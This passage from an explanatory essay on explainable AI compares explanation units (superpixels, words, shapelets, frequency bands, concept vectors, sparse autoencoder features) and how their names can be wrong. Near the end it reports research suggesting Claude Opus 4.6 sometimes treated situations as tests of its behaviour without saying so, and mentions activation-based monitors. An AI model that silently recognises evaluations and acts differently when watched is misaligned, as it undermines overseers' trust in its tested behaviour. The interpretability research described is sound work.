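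"Ambulance" came from a sentence Delaunay had added as a distraction, which said that the patient had come by ambulance because a relative insisted. A doctor who sees that word ranked second can immediately ask whether the model treats arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity, which she could not ask about a pixel. However, "slurred speech" is one symptom, and SHAP had to split its credit between two words.

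Joining words into phrases fixes this, and Sokol and Flach recommend it for words that depend on each other. In the film-review model, "not bad" then gets a single score of +1. But somebody has to decide which words belong together, and a phrase occurs in fewer texts than a word, so its importance is averaged over fewer cases.

### Windows, patterns and frequencies

A time series can be cut into windows of equal length, but a window keeps the same meaning across recordings only if the recordings line up. In daily records of electricity use, the meaning of "7 to 9 in the morning" is as stable as that of a table column. In heart traces that start at a random moment, the third second may contain a heartbeat in one recording and a pause in the next. Equal windows can also cut a heartbeat in half.

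*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses shapelets, which are short typical patterns such as the spike in a heartbeat. It learns a small set of them from the whole dataset, choosing patterns that help separate the classes, closely match real stretches of signal and differ from each other. To explain a new recording, it slides each pattern along the signal and marks the stretches where the match is strong enough. It then uses these stretches as the players in a Shapley calculation.

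To remove a stretch, the method draws a straight line between the values at its two ends:

$$B_t=X_{\text{start}}+\frac{t-t_{\text{start}}}{t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{start}}}\,(X_{\text{end}}-X_{\text{start}}).$$

If the signal is 70 at the start of the gap and 74 at the end, a line between them rises gently. Filling the gap with zeros would add a sudden drop and a sudden rise that were not in the patient's signal.

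Huang and colleagues tested the method on heart recordings in which the medically important part of each beat was marked. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding all of the marked parts and little else, it scored 0.72, compared with 0.66 for the next best method. Replacing the straight line with zeros lowered the score only to 0.71, so the fill mattered much less here than in the dog photograph. The marks show what doctors look at, but the model may have used something else. However, the method also did best on average in a test on 112 other datasets. In that test, the researchers hid the parts of each series that an explainer had ranked lowest and checked how well the model still classified it.

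A shapelet has the advantage of being the same pattern in every recording, so its importance can be averaged over patients like that of a column. Like V14, it has no descriptive name, but a cardiologist can look at its shape and may recognise it. Someone must choose the number and length of the patterns and the threshold for a match before shapelets can be used, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that good values may differ between datasets.

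Some properties of a signal have no place in time at all. A tremor may run through a whole recording, and the relevant fact is how fast it is. Suppose a model scores the total energy of a ten-second movement signal (the sum of its squared values), and removing a unit sets it to zero. The signal can be divided into ten one-second windows or into ten equally wide frequency bands. SHAP then gives these results:

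| Signal | Ten time windows | Ten frequency bands |
|---|---|---|
| Steady tremor at one speed | A tenth of the credit each | All the credit to one band |
| One sharp jolt | All the credit to one window | A tenth of the credit each |

Each division gives a clear explanation for one signal and a blurred one for the other. A jolt spreads evenly across the frequency bands because a single sharp spike contains all frequencies at equal strength.

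The explainer can use frequency bands even though the model expects ordinary readings, provided that the transform is reversible. Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-Based Health Monitoring*, set out the procedure. A transform $F$ turns the signal $x$ into components, the explainer weakens or removes some of them, and the inverse transform turns the rest back into a signal. With $w$ for the weights of the components, the model $M$ receives

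$$x'=F^{-1}\bigl(w\cdot F(x)\bigr),$$

and when every weight is 1, $x'$ equals $x$. Nobody has to retrain the model.

Kuschel and colleagues point out that frequency bands help only when experts in the field attach a meaning to them. They therefore propose components chosen for each sensor, such as the steady pull of gravity and the wearer's movement in accelerometer readings. These components have names and mean the same thing for every wearer, so explanations can be combined across patients.

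The method looks for the smallest weights that keep the model's output within a set distance of the original, and reports the components that remain. It doesn't compute Shapley values. The resulting list is short, but it may mislead when two components carry the same information, because the search can drop either one and the reader may then conclude that the model ignores it.

Removal needs care here too, because taking every component out of a heart-rate signal would leave a heart rate of zero, which does not occur in training data from living patients. Kuschel and colleagues therefore always keep a baseline component, the average of the training data. The explanation then describes how the patient differs from a typical level, much as SHAP, applied to a table, compares an applicant with the average one.

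### The sepia photograph

The same idea helps with Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A small calculation shows why superpixels can't explain that label. Suppose the model's score is the share of the picture that has a sepia tint, the whole picture has one, and LIME divides it into ten equal segments:

| What the explainer switches off | Explanation |
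|---|---|
| Segments, filled with neutral grey | 0.1 for every segment |
| Segments, filled with their own average colour | 0 for every segment |
| The tint of the whole picture | 1 for the tint |

Filling hidden segments with grey gives a correct but useless explanation, in which every segment matters equally. A model that responded to film grain would produce the same ten numbers. Filling each hidden segment with its average colour gives a worse explanation. The average colour of a sepia segment is still sepia, so hiding segments never changes the score and none of them seems to matter.

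A unit can also be a property, such as tint, rather than a place. Software can split a photograph into brightness and tint and later recombine them, just as a signal can be split into frequencies. The explainer can then remove the tint, leaving a black-and-white picture. Tint behaves almost exactly like a column because it has a name, means the same in every photograph and is easy to remove. But somebody has to think of tint before testing it, which is one reason researchers also search for concepts in a model's activations.

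Hryniewska and colleagues built this kind of test into their software. Besides drawing segments, users can change the colour, shape or position of an area and see how the prediction responds. Their example is a photograph of a skin lesion, which a network identified as a common mole with 55 per cent probability:

| Change to the picture | Most probable class |
|---|---|
| None | Common mole (55%) |
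| Different colour for the lesion | Benign keratosis (99.8%) |
| Larger lesion | Melanoma (53%) |
| Hair removed | Melanoma |

LIME would credit the lesion, and a doctor might be satisfied that the network had used the right part of the image. The edits show how strongly the answer depends on colour, which no map of segments could reveal. They also show that the hair affects the answer, although it has nothing to do with the diagnosis. These findings come from one picture, and the network was right only 65 per cent of the time. A doctor also has to judge each edit, since a real change in a lesion's colour or outline might justify a different diagnosis.

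### Good enough for what?

Many people who use LIME on pictures would reply that they don't need anything as tidy as a column, because a rough patch is enough to show whether the model is relying on something absurd. The evidence largely supports them. Superpixels were enough for students to notice that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, and text boxes were enough to expose the identification codes. In both cases the fault was in a particular part of the input, and people could recognise what was there.

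More detailed claims are more likely to be wrong. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues could check them because they knew how much each part of their artificial birds mattered. They removed a wing or a beak, recorded the change in the network's score and compared it with the explanation. LIME distinguished important areas from random places well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but it divided the credit among the parts poorly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, its similarity to the correct division was only 0.29, and SHAP's was 0.34.

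The test put superpixels at a disadvantage because the birds were plain silhouettes, so Quickshift had no change of colour to separate wing from body. SHAP also had only 25 samples per picture. Real photographs have more edges, but some come from shadows and patterns rather than boundaries between parts.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also turned the outlines of the birds into time series of up to 1,251 points:

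| Explainer | Units | Similarity to the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Single time points | 0.007 |
| T-SHAP, a version of SHAP for time series | Windows of a tenth of the series | 0.42 |
| LIME | Single time points | 0.44 |
| RISE, which hides random stretches | Single time points, hidden in smooth stretches | 0.52 |

SHAP failed almost completely on single time points but did much better with windows. LIME did slightly better without windows, so larger units aren't always necessary for accuracy. Their main benefit may be that a person can read ten scores but not a thousand. On a table, SHAP scored 0.60 and LIME 0.56, but the table had only three columns, which made the task much easier.

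The kinds of unit also differ in how well they carry over to other inputs, which matters to anyone who wants to describe a model in general and not just one prediction:

| Unit | Means something alone | Same meaning in the next input | What removal leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superpixel | Sometimes | No | A patch of flat colour |
| Outlined object | Usually | Only if it has a label | A hole in the shape of the object |
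| Word | Usually | Mostly | A broken or altered sentence |
| Time window | Sometimes | Only in aligned recordings | A flat or straight stretch |
| Shapelet | If an expert recognises it | Yes | A straight line |
| Frequency band | If experts use it | Yes | A signal without that rhythm |

An engineer can easily check whether the units are good enough for a single picture by running the explainer again with another segmentation and another fill. If the snow stays at the top of the list, she can be fairly confident that the classifier uses that part of the picture. If the ranking changes, it depended on how the software divided the picture or filled the gaps, and she shouldn't use it to judge the model.

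## Can concepts taken from inside the model supply the missing features?

An explainer could switch off the sepia tint of a photograph only because somebody had thought to treat tint as a feature. Another approach is to look for features inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, and a property such as "striped" may produce a recognisable pattern in them. If it does, an explanation can use that property even though no single pixel or segment represents it. Researchers call such properties concepts.

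Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, explain the appeal of concepts with a photograph of a red sports car. A heatmap can highlight the car, but the reader can't tell from it whether the network responded to a car, to the colour red or to sportiness. With separate scores for "car", "red" and "sporty", the reader could tell, as long as the names are right.

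### A direction for stripes

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to a concept that the user chooses. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras:

1. She collects some pictures of striped things and some pictures of other things.
2. She runs the network on all of them and records the activations $h(x)$ at one layer.
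3. She fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The direction that leads most directly from the other pictures to the striped ones is the concept vector $v_C$.
4. For each zebra photograph, she calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the zebra score.

If $g_k$ is the part of the network that turns the activations into a score for class $k$, the sensitivity for one picture is

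$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla g_k\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\cdot v_C ,$$

and the TCAV score is the share of pictures of that class for which $S_{C,k}(x)$ is positive. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score in 85 of 100 zebra photographs, stripes get 0.85. Random directions also raise the score in some photographs, so users compare the result with directions fitted to random pictures.

A concept vector has two of the advantages of a table column. "Striped" means something by itself, and the same vector applies to every photograph. TCAV also removes nothing from the photograph, so it doesn't need grey patches or other fills. But it measures the effect of a tiny step towards the concept, which may differ from the effect of taking the stripes away. It also doesn't account for the size of the effect, so a concept that raises the class score very slightly in every photograph gets the maximum TCAV score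 of 1.

The engineer names the concept when she chooses the examples, and the name can be wrong if her examples have something else in common. For example, a layer might have only two activations, one that is 1 for red shapes and one that is 1 for triangles, in a network whose score depends only on the triangle activation. To keep the arithmetic simple, the concept vector here runs from the average activations of the other pictures to the average activations of the red ones.

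| Red pictures that are triangles | Other pictures that are triangles | Vector for "red" | Cosine similarity to the vector for "triangle" | TCAV score for "red" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 20% | (1, 0.6) | 0.88 | 1 |
| 100% | 0% | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The network ignores colour, yet "red" gets a perfect score in the last two rows. A linear classifier could avoid the mistake in the second row but not in the third, where the pictures give it no way to tell red from triangular.

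Nicolson (2024), in *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, examined this problem with artificial pictures in which red and triangles appeared together more and more often. Vectors for concepts that appear together can become entangled, and a vector can also depend on where its concept appears in the example pictures. Nicolson also found that vectors for one concept can be inconsistent between layers, so a TCAV score from one layer may not hold for the next. All three properties affected explanations of a network that classifies melanomas. Nicolson recommends fitting vectors in several layers, checking whether the vectors for related concepts are as similar as expected, and plotting which parts of the picture a vector responds to.

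Comparing vectors can reveal an entangled name only if somebody has fitted a vector for the other concept, so an engineer who never thinks of triangles has no triangle vector to compare with "red". Nicolson's own method, TextCAVs, makes it easier to try many concepts because it builds each vector from a written description instead of labelled pictures. It passes the description through CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a common form, and then converts the result into the activations of the network under study. Nicolson used it to look for faults in a chest X-ray classifier. The conversion is learned from data, so it is another possible source of wrong names.

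### Clusters that people have to name

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody proposes. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a method meant to find candidates automatically. ACE divides each of about 50 photographs of one class three times, into 15, 50 and 80 superpixels, to capture whole objects, parts and textures. It enlarges each segment to full picture size, runs the network on it and groups segments with similar activations. It then discards segments that fit their group badly and computes a TCAV score for each group.

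Superpixels from different pictures don't normally correspond to each other, but ACE puts the ears from many pictures into one group and can then measure that group's importance for the whole class.

Nobody has named the groups at this point. Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes of the ImageNet collection and asked about 30 people to look at some of the results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
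| Find the odd one out among six images, using ACE's groups | 99% correct |
| The same task with concepts that people had labelled | 97% correct |
| Tell segments from one group apart from random segments | 95.6% correct |
| Describe the group in one word | 56% chose the most common word or a synonym |

People easily saw that the segments belonged together, but agreed much less about what the segments showed. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Saying that the network relies on faces is different from saying that it relies on people, and the segments fit both explanations. The groups were tidy partly because ACE had already removed the segments that didn't fit.

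Some of the findings are useful even without an exact name for the group. The most important group for "basketball" showed the players' jerseys rather than the ball, and 48 of the 50 training pictures that Ghorbani and colleagues inspected contained a jersey. In another test, they scattered examples of a class's four most important groups at random over a blank picture. For 20 classes, including zebras, the network still classified the picture correctly more than 80 per cent of the time. An engineer can learn from this that the network hardly relies on where the parts are, which she couldn't have learned from a heatmap.

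Asking several people to name a group works well for finding vague names but poorly for finding wrong ones. Jerseys have colours, folds, numbers and people inside them, so 30 people could all write "jersey" for a group that the network treats as "shiny fabric".

### From an image to a table row

A concept bottleneck model, introduced by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in 2020, predicts named concepts first and then uses only those concepts to predict the answer:

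$$x \;\xrightarrow{\;\phi\;}\; c=(c_1,\dots,c_n)\;\xrightarrow{\;\psi\;}\; y .$$

Training needs two kinds of labels, the right answer for each picture and the right value of each concept, and penalises errors in both. The second stage $\psi$ is often a weighted sum. A model for skin lesions might give "irregular border" 0.9 and "several colours" 0.2, and compute a melanoma score of $3\times0.9+2\times0.2=3.1$, with 2.7 from the border and 0.4 from the colours.

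The picture is now a table row with two named columns, so every method that works for tables works for the second stage. SHAP can explain it, and a doctor who thinks the border is regular can set the border value to 0 and see the score fall to 0.4. However, this isn't a post-hoc explanation, because a hospital that already uses an ordinary network would have to replace it, and the concepts would explain only the new model's predictions.

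The concept names come from the people who labelled the training pictures. Most researchers check the predicted concepts by comparing them with labels for new pictures. Marconato and colleagues argue that this isn't enough, because a concept score can carry information about something other than the concept, which researchers call concept leakage.

In their example, a network learns to predict the shape and size of white shapes on a black background, with full labels for both. The shapes are always in the centre of these pictures. Then the shapes move, and a second model has to tell from the shape and size scores alone whether a shape is nearer the top right or the bottom left corner. It often does better than guessing, so the scores must also contain information about position.

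A made-up set of scores shows how this can happen without a single mistake about size:

| Picture | Score for "large" |
|---|---|
| Large shape, top right | 0.9 |
| Large shape, bottom left | 0.8 |
| Small shape, top right | 0.2 |
| Small shape, bottom left | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the network is right about size every time. But anyone who knows the pattern can also read the position from the decimals, and so can a flexible second stage. Suppose a user corrects the 0.8 to 0.9 because the shape is plainly large. The user means to change only the size, but in the second stage's input, 0.9 also indicates that the shape is in the other corner.

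Rounding the scores to 0 and 1 would stop this particular leak, and some researchers blame leakage on using continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues define leakage more generally, as the extra accuracy that the best possible predictor gets from the concept scores on a task they should be useless for. That definition also covers rounded scores, which can leak if the network's mistakes about size depend on position.

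### What would make a name correct?

Marconato and colleagues describe naming as a game. A person has a set of knobs, each changing one property of the input that they understand, such as size or colour. They turn one knob at a time and watch the machine's scores. If they can match a score to a knob, they can give the score that knob's name.

For this to work, every score $M_j$ that is supposed to be interpretable must have the form

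$$M_j=\mu_j\bigl(G_{\pi(j)},\,N_j\bigr),$$

where $G_{\pi(j)}$ is the one property that the score follows and $N_j$ is random noise. Two conditions apply. While that property stays fixed, changing any other property must leave the score alone. And as the property increases, the score must on average either always rise or always fall.

| What a score called "size" does | Follows one property only | Moves steadily in one direction |
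|---|---|---|
| Rises with size | Yes | Yes |
| Rises with size, and also as the shape moves right | No | Yes |
| High for small and large shapes, low for medium ones | Yes | No |

Researchers often aim only for the first condition, which they call disentanglement. The last row shows why Marconato and colleagues consider it insufficient. The score in that row depends only on size, yet a user who sees it go up doesn't know whether the shape grew or shrank. Stretching or flipping a property's scale is harmless, as is having two scores for the same property.

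The first condition is about how a score responds when somebody changes a property, not how often properties occur together. Even if most red things in the data are triangles, a "red" score can still pass if repainting a shape changes the score and reshaping it doesn't. The vector (1, 0.6) from the TCAV example fails because turning a red square into a red triangle raises its score by about half a point. The game would also reveal that the loan columns' names were swapped, because turning the knob for debt would change the column called "missed payment". Marconato and colleagues prove that scores meeting both conditions can't leak.

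Like semantic match, this account makes a name correct only for a particular reader. It can also be hard to apply. Software can move a white shape without changing anything else, but nobody can alter only the patient's age in a chest X-ray. The test also finds a leak only if someone thinks to vary the property that leaks. Position was an obvious property to vary for shapes on a black background, but in hospital images the leak might come from the make of the scanner, which is easier to overlook.

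### Thousands of features without names

A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations and leaves the naming until the end. It is a small network trained to rebuild each activation vector $a$ from a few entries in a long list of features:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a+b_e),\qquad \hat a=W_d z+b_d,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j |z_j| .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate copies, and the second part penalises using many features at once. Some versions instead keep only the largest few. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the space of activations, like a concept vector, but found without anyone supplying examples.

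A hypothetical example with two neurons shows why this might help. A cat's face produces the activations (1, 0) and the front of a car produces (1, 1). The first neuron responds to both, so neither "cat" nor "car" is a good name for it. A sparse autoencoder can describe either picture with one feature if it learns (1, 0) and (1, 1), so it would tend to learn those two features, which are easy to name.

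Features from real models are harder to interpret, and there are many of them. The intensive-care patterns that Yeo and colleagues compared with scores for single cells came from an autoencoder with 1,280 features. A language model labelled each feature after looking at the patients for whom it was most active. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 of the labels and gave average scores between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. These scores are encouraging, but a medically plausible label can still misdescribe what activates the feature.

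In the same study, Yeo and colleagues removed the parts of their method that confine each feature to certain periods and group its variables by organ system. The features explained the model's predictions about as faithfully as before, but a measure of how far each one was limited to a single system fell from 91.9 to 36.9 per cent. Since faithfulness hardly distinguishes the two sets of features, the readable set reflects the researchers' preference for features that doctors can read at least as much as anything in the model.

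The features also change somewhat from one training run to the next. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the procedure, matching features shared 77 per cent of their variables. Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders trained from different random starting points learn different sets of features, and that autoencoders with random parts do as well as fully trained ones on some standard tests. If two runs produce different lists of features, neither can be the unique list of the network's parts.

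Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, that most of this effort is unnecessary because the network's own neurons are easier to read than people thought. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image network, were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after ordinary improvements to its architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it holds up, researchers could skip the autoencoder but would still have to name the neurons.

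Nobody can read 1,280 scores, let alone 33,000, so an explanation has to be limited to a few. Yeo and colleagues train a second component that selects up to 64 features relevant to each patient. Shorter lists may be enough for some image classes, since in ACE the five most important groups alone restored about 80 per cent of the network's accuracy. These numbers depend on how many concepts the models need, not how many a person can keep track of, and a doctor with ten minutes may well manage fewer than 64.

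### Testing an automatic label

People most often check a feature's label by seeing whether it fits the inputs that activate the feature most strongly. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows what this check misses, using six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. In this example, a neuron responds to the pets, meaning the dogs and the cat.

| Label | Active pictures that the label fits | Pictures fitting the label that are active | Overlap of the two sets |
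|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |

The usual check corresponds to the first column of percentages. It doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", because someone who looks only at strongly activating pictures never sees the flamingo. The second column has the opposite fault, because "dog" and "cat" pass even though they are too narrow. The last column divides the number of pictures in both sets by the number in either, and only the right label gets 1.

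Oikarinen and colleagues applied two tests to 18 ways of scoring labels. One test deletes half of the places where a concept is marked as present, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds places where it isn't present, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall both times. Only 5 of the 18 passed. The correlation between a label and a feature passed when computed on all the data, but failed when computed on a sample of strongly activating inputs and random ones, which is a common shortcut. Many published labels were therefore checked with methods that wouldn't have detected a label that was much too broad.

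Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing is a minimum requirement. Their scores compare a label with the inputs that activate a feature, but don't measure how the feature affects the output. A feature that responds to pets might raise the probability of "vet", or it might have no effect.

The research group EleutherAI has worked on a more demanding test, in which a language model reads only the labels and the input and guesses how active each feature should be. The researchers then put the guesses into the original model in place of the real values. The model should behave almost as before if every label is right, and noticeably worse if a label is bad. But the autoencoder's copies of the activations are imperfect, so using them changes the model's behaviour somewhat even without any guessed values.

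### From activations to sentences

Some recent methods translate activations directly into prose instead of using a fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two copies of a language model. One copy, $V$, receives an activation vector $a$ and writes a description of it. The other, $R$, reconstructs the vector from the description alone. Training aims to minimize the difference between $a$ and the reconstruction, $R(V(a))$.

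The text therefore takes the place of the sparse features, and the model generates the names itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training, for example about a user's job when it could be inferred from the conversation. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test of its behaviour without saying so in its answers. The researchers checked such findings with other methods, which matters because the training doesn't explicitly reward true descriptions.

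Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description either. Suppose $V$ writes "the user is a nurse" for every activation that encodes a French speaker, and $R$ has learned to turn that sentence back into the right vector. As with the swapped loan columns, the name is wrong, but the reconstruction is still perfect because both copies of the model use the name consistently. Both copies start as ordinary language models, so they will probably use most words in roughly their ordinary senses, but the objective doesn't require it.

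*LatentQA* uses supervised training for a similar goal. It trains a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers, so that a user can ask about an activation in plain language. The names come from the training answers, which are generated automatically, so the decoder would learn any systematic error in them.

Researchers have been turning from the older programme to these methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team had mainly aimed to break networks down into interpretable components and explain how these interact. A complete account has proved difficult, but translating activations into text is proving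 tractable, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools. Lindsey adds that they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Errors in translation do less harm in monitoring than in explaining a loan decision. If a description wrongly suggests that a model is hiding something, an engineer investigates and finds nothing, but an applicant who receives a wrong reason can't investigate it. She also can't learn from the description how many points each statement was worth. An explainer could try to measure this by deleting one sentence, rebuilding the activation from the rest and running the model on it, but the result would depend on how $V$ divided its description into sentences.

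### Putting the concepts in from the start

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, fault all attempts to find concepts after training for assuming that the model's activations are already organised into units that people understand. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not encourage the model to organise its activations this way or to respond sensibly when an explainer removes something.

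Part of their evidence concerns probes, which are classifiers trained to read a concept from activations, much like the first steps of TCAV. A probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model never uses the concept, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. TCAV's sensitivity calculation partly addresses this problem by testing whether the score responds to the direction, but it doesn't show that the direction is a variable the model normally uses.

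Their alternative is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept bottleneck just before its output. The score $\ell_y$ of each possible next token $y$ is a sum,

$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y),$$

where $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is whatever the concepts don't account for. If the score for "goal" is 6, with 4 points from "sports", 0.5 from "Spain" and 1.5 left over, then taking out "sports" lowers it by exactly 4. No surrogate or sampling is involved, and the unexplained quarter is in plain view.

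A bottleneck for skin lesions may need a dozen concepts, but one for a language model has to cover nearly everything people write about. Madsen and colleagues built an annotation system that collected hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. In their model, Steerling-8B, the concept layer takes up 4 per cent of the parameters. The model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments with models of different sizes, the penalty for using concepts didn't grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and passed more of each prediction through them.

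This is strong evidence against the assumption that readable models must be weak, at least at this size. Every run also uses the same library of concepts, which reduces the problem of different runs producing different features. But the exact sum guarantees only that each concept's contribution is reported correctly, not that its label is complete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. They treat leakage as a failure of the label rather than of the arithmetic.

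### Has the naming problem moved?

Defenders of concepts can argue that the problem is now at least manageable. Every reader has to guess what a heatmap means for each new picture, whereas one name for a concept vector or feature applies to millions of inputs, so it is worth checking carefully. Researchers can check it by comparing vectors, looking for leaks, changing one property at a time, or scoring the label against inputs where the feature is inactive. A name can also be good enough for its purpose without being exact. The label "jersey" was enough for an engineer to see that a network might miss a basketball game played in T-shirts.

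The opposing argument is that concept names have weaker support than a table's column names. A column called "income" holds incomes because someone asked applicants for their income and recorded the answers before any model existed. A concept score is computed from a model's activations, and the basis for its name depends on the method. In TCAV the name depends on which example pictures someone chose, and in ACE it depends on a brief look at some image segments. A concept bottleneck takes its names from labels that the network may have learned to predict from the wrong cues. With sparse autoencoders, the name often comes from another model's interpretation of a few inputs, so the reader has to trust two models instead of one.

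Feature 812 of an autoencoder is in this respect harder to interpret than V14 in the card-fraud table. V14 looks just as anonymous, but the bank can say exactly which columns went into it and in what proportions. Nobody has such a list for feature 812. Its weights are all available, but they lead back to other activations and eventually to pixels or tokens.
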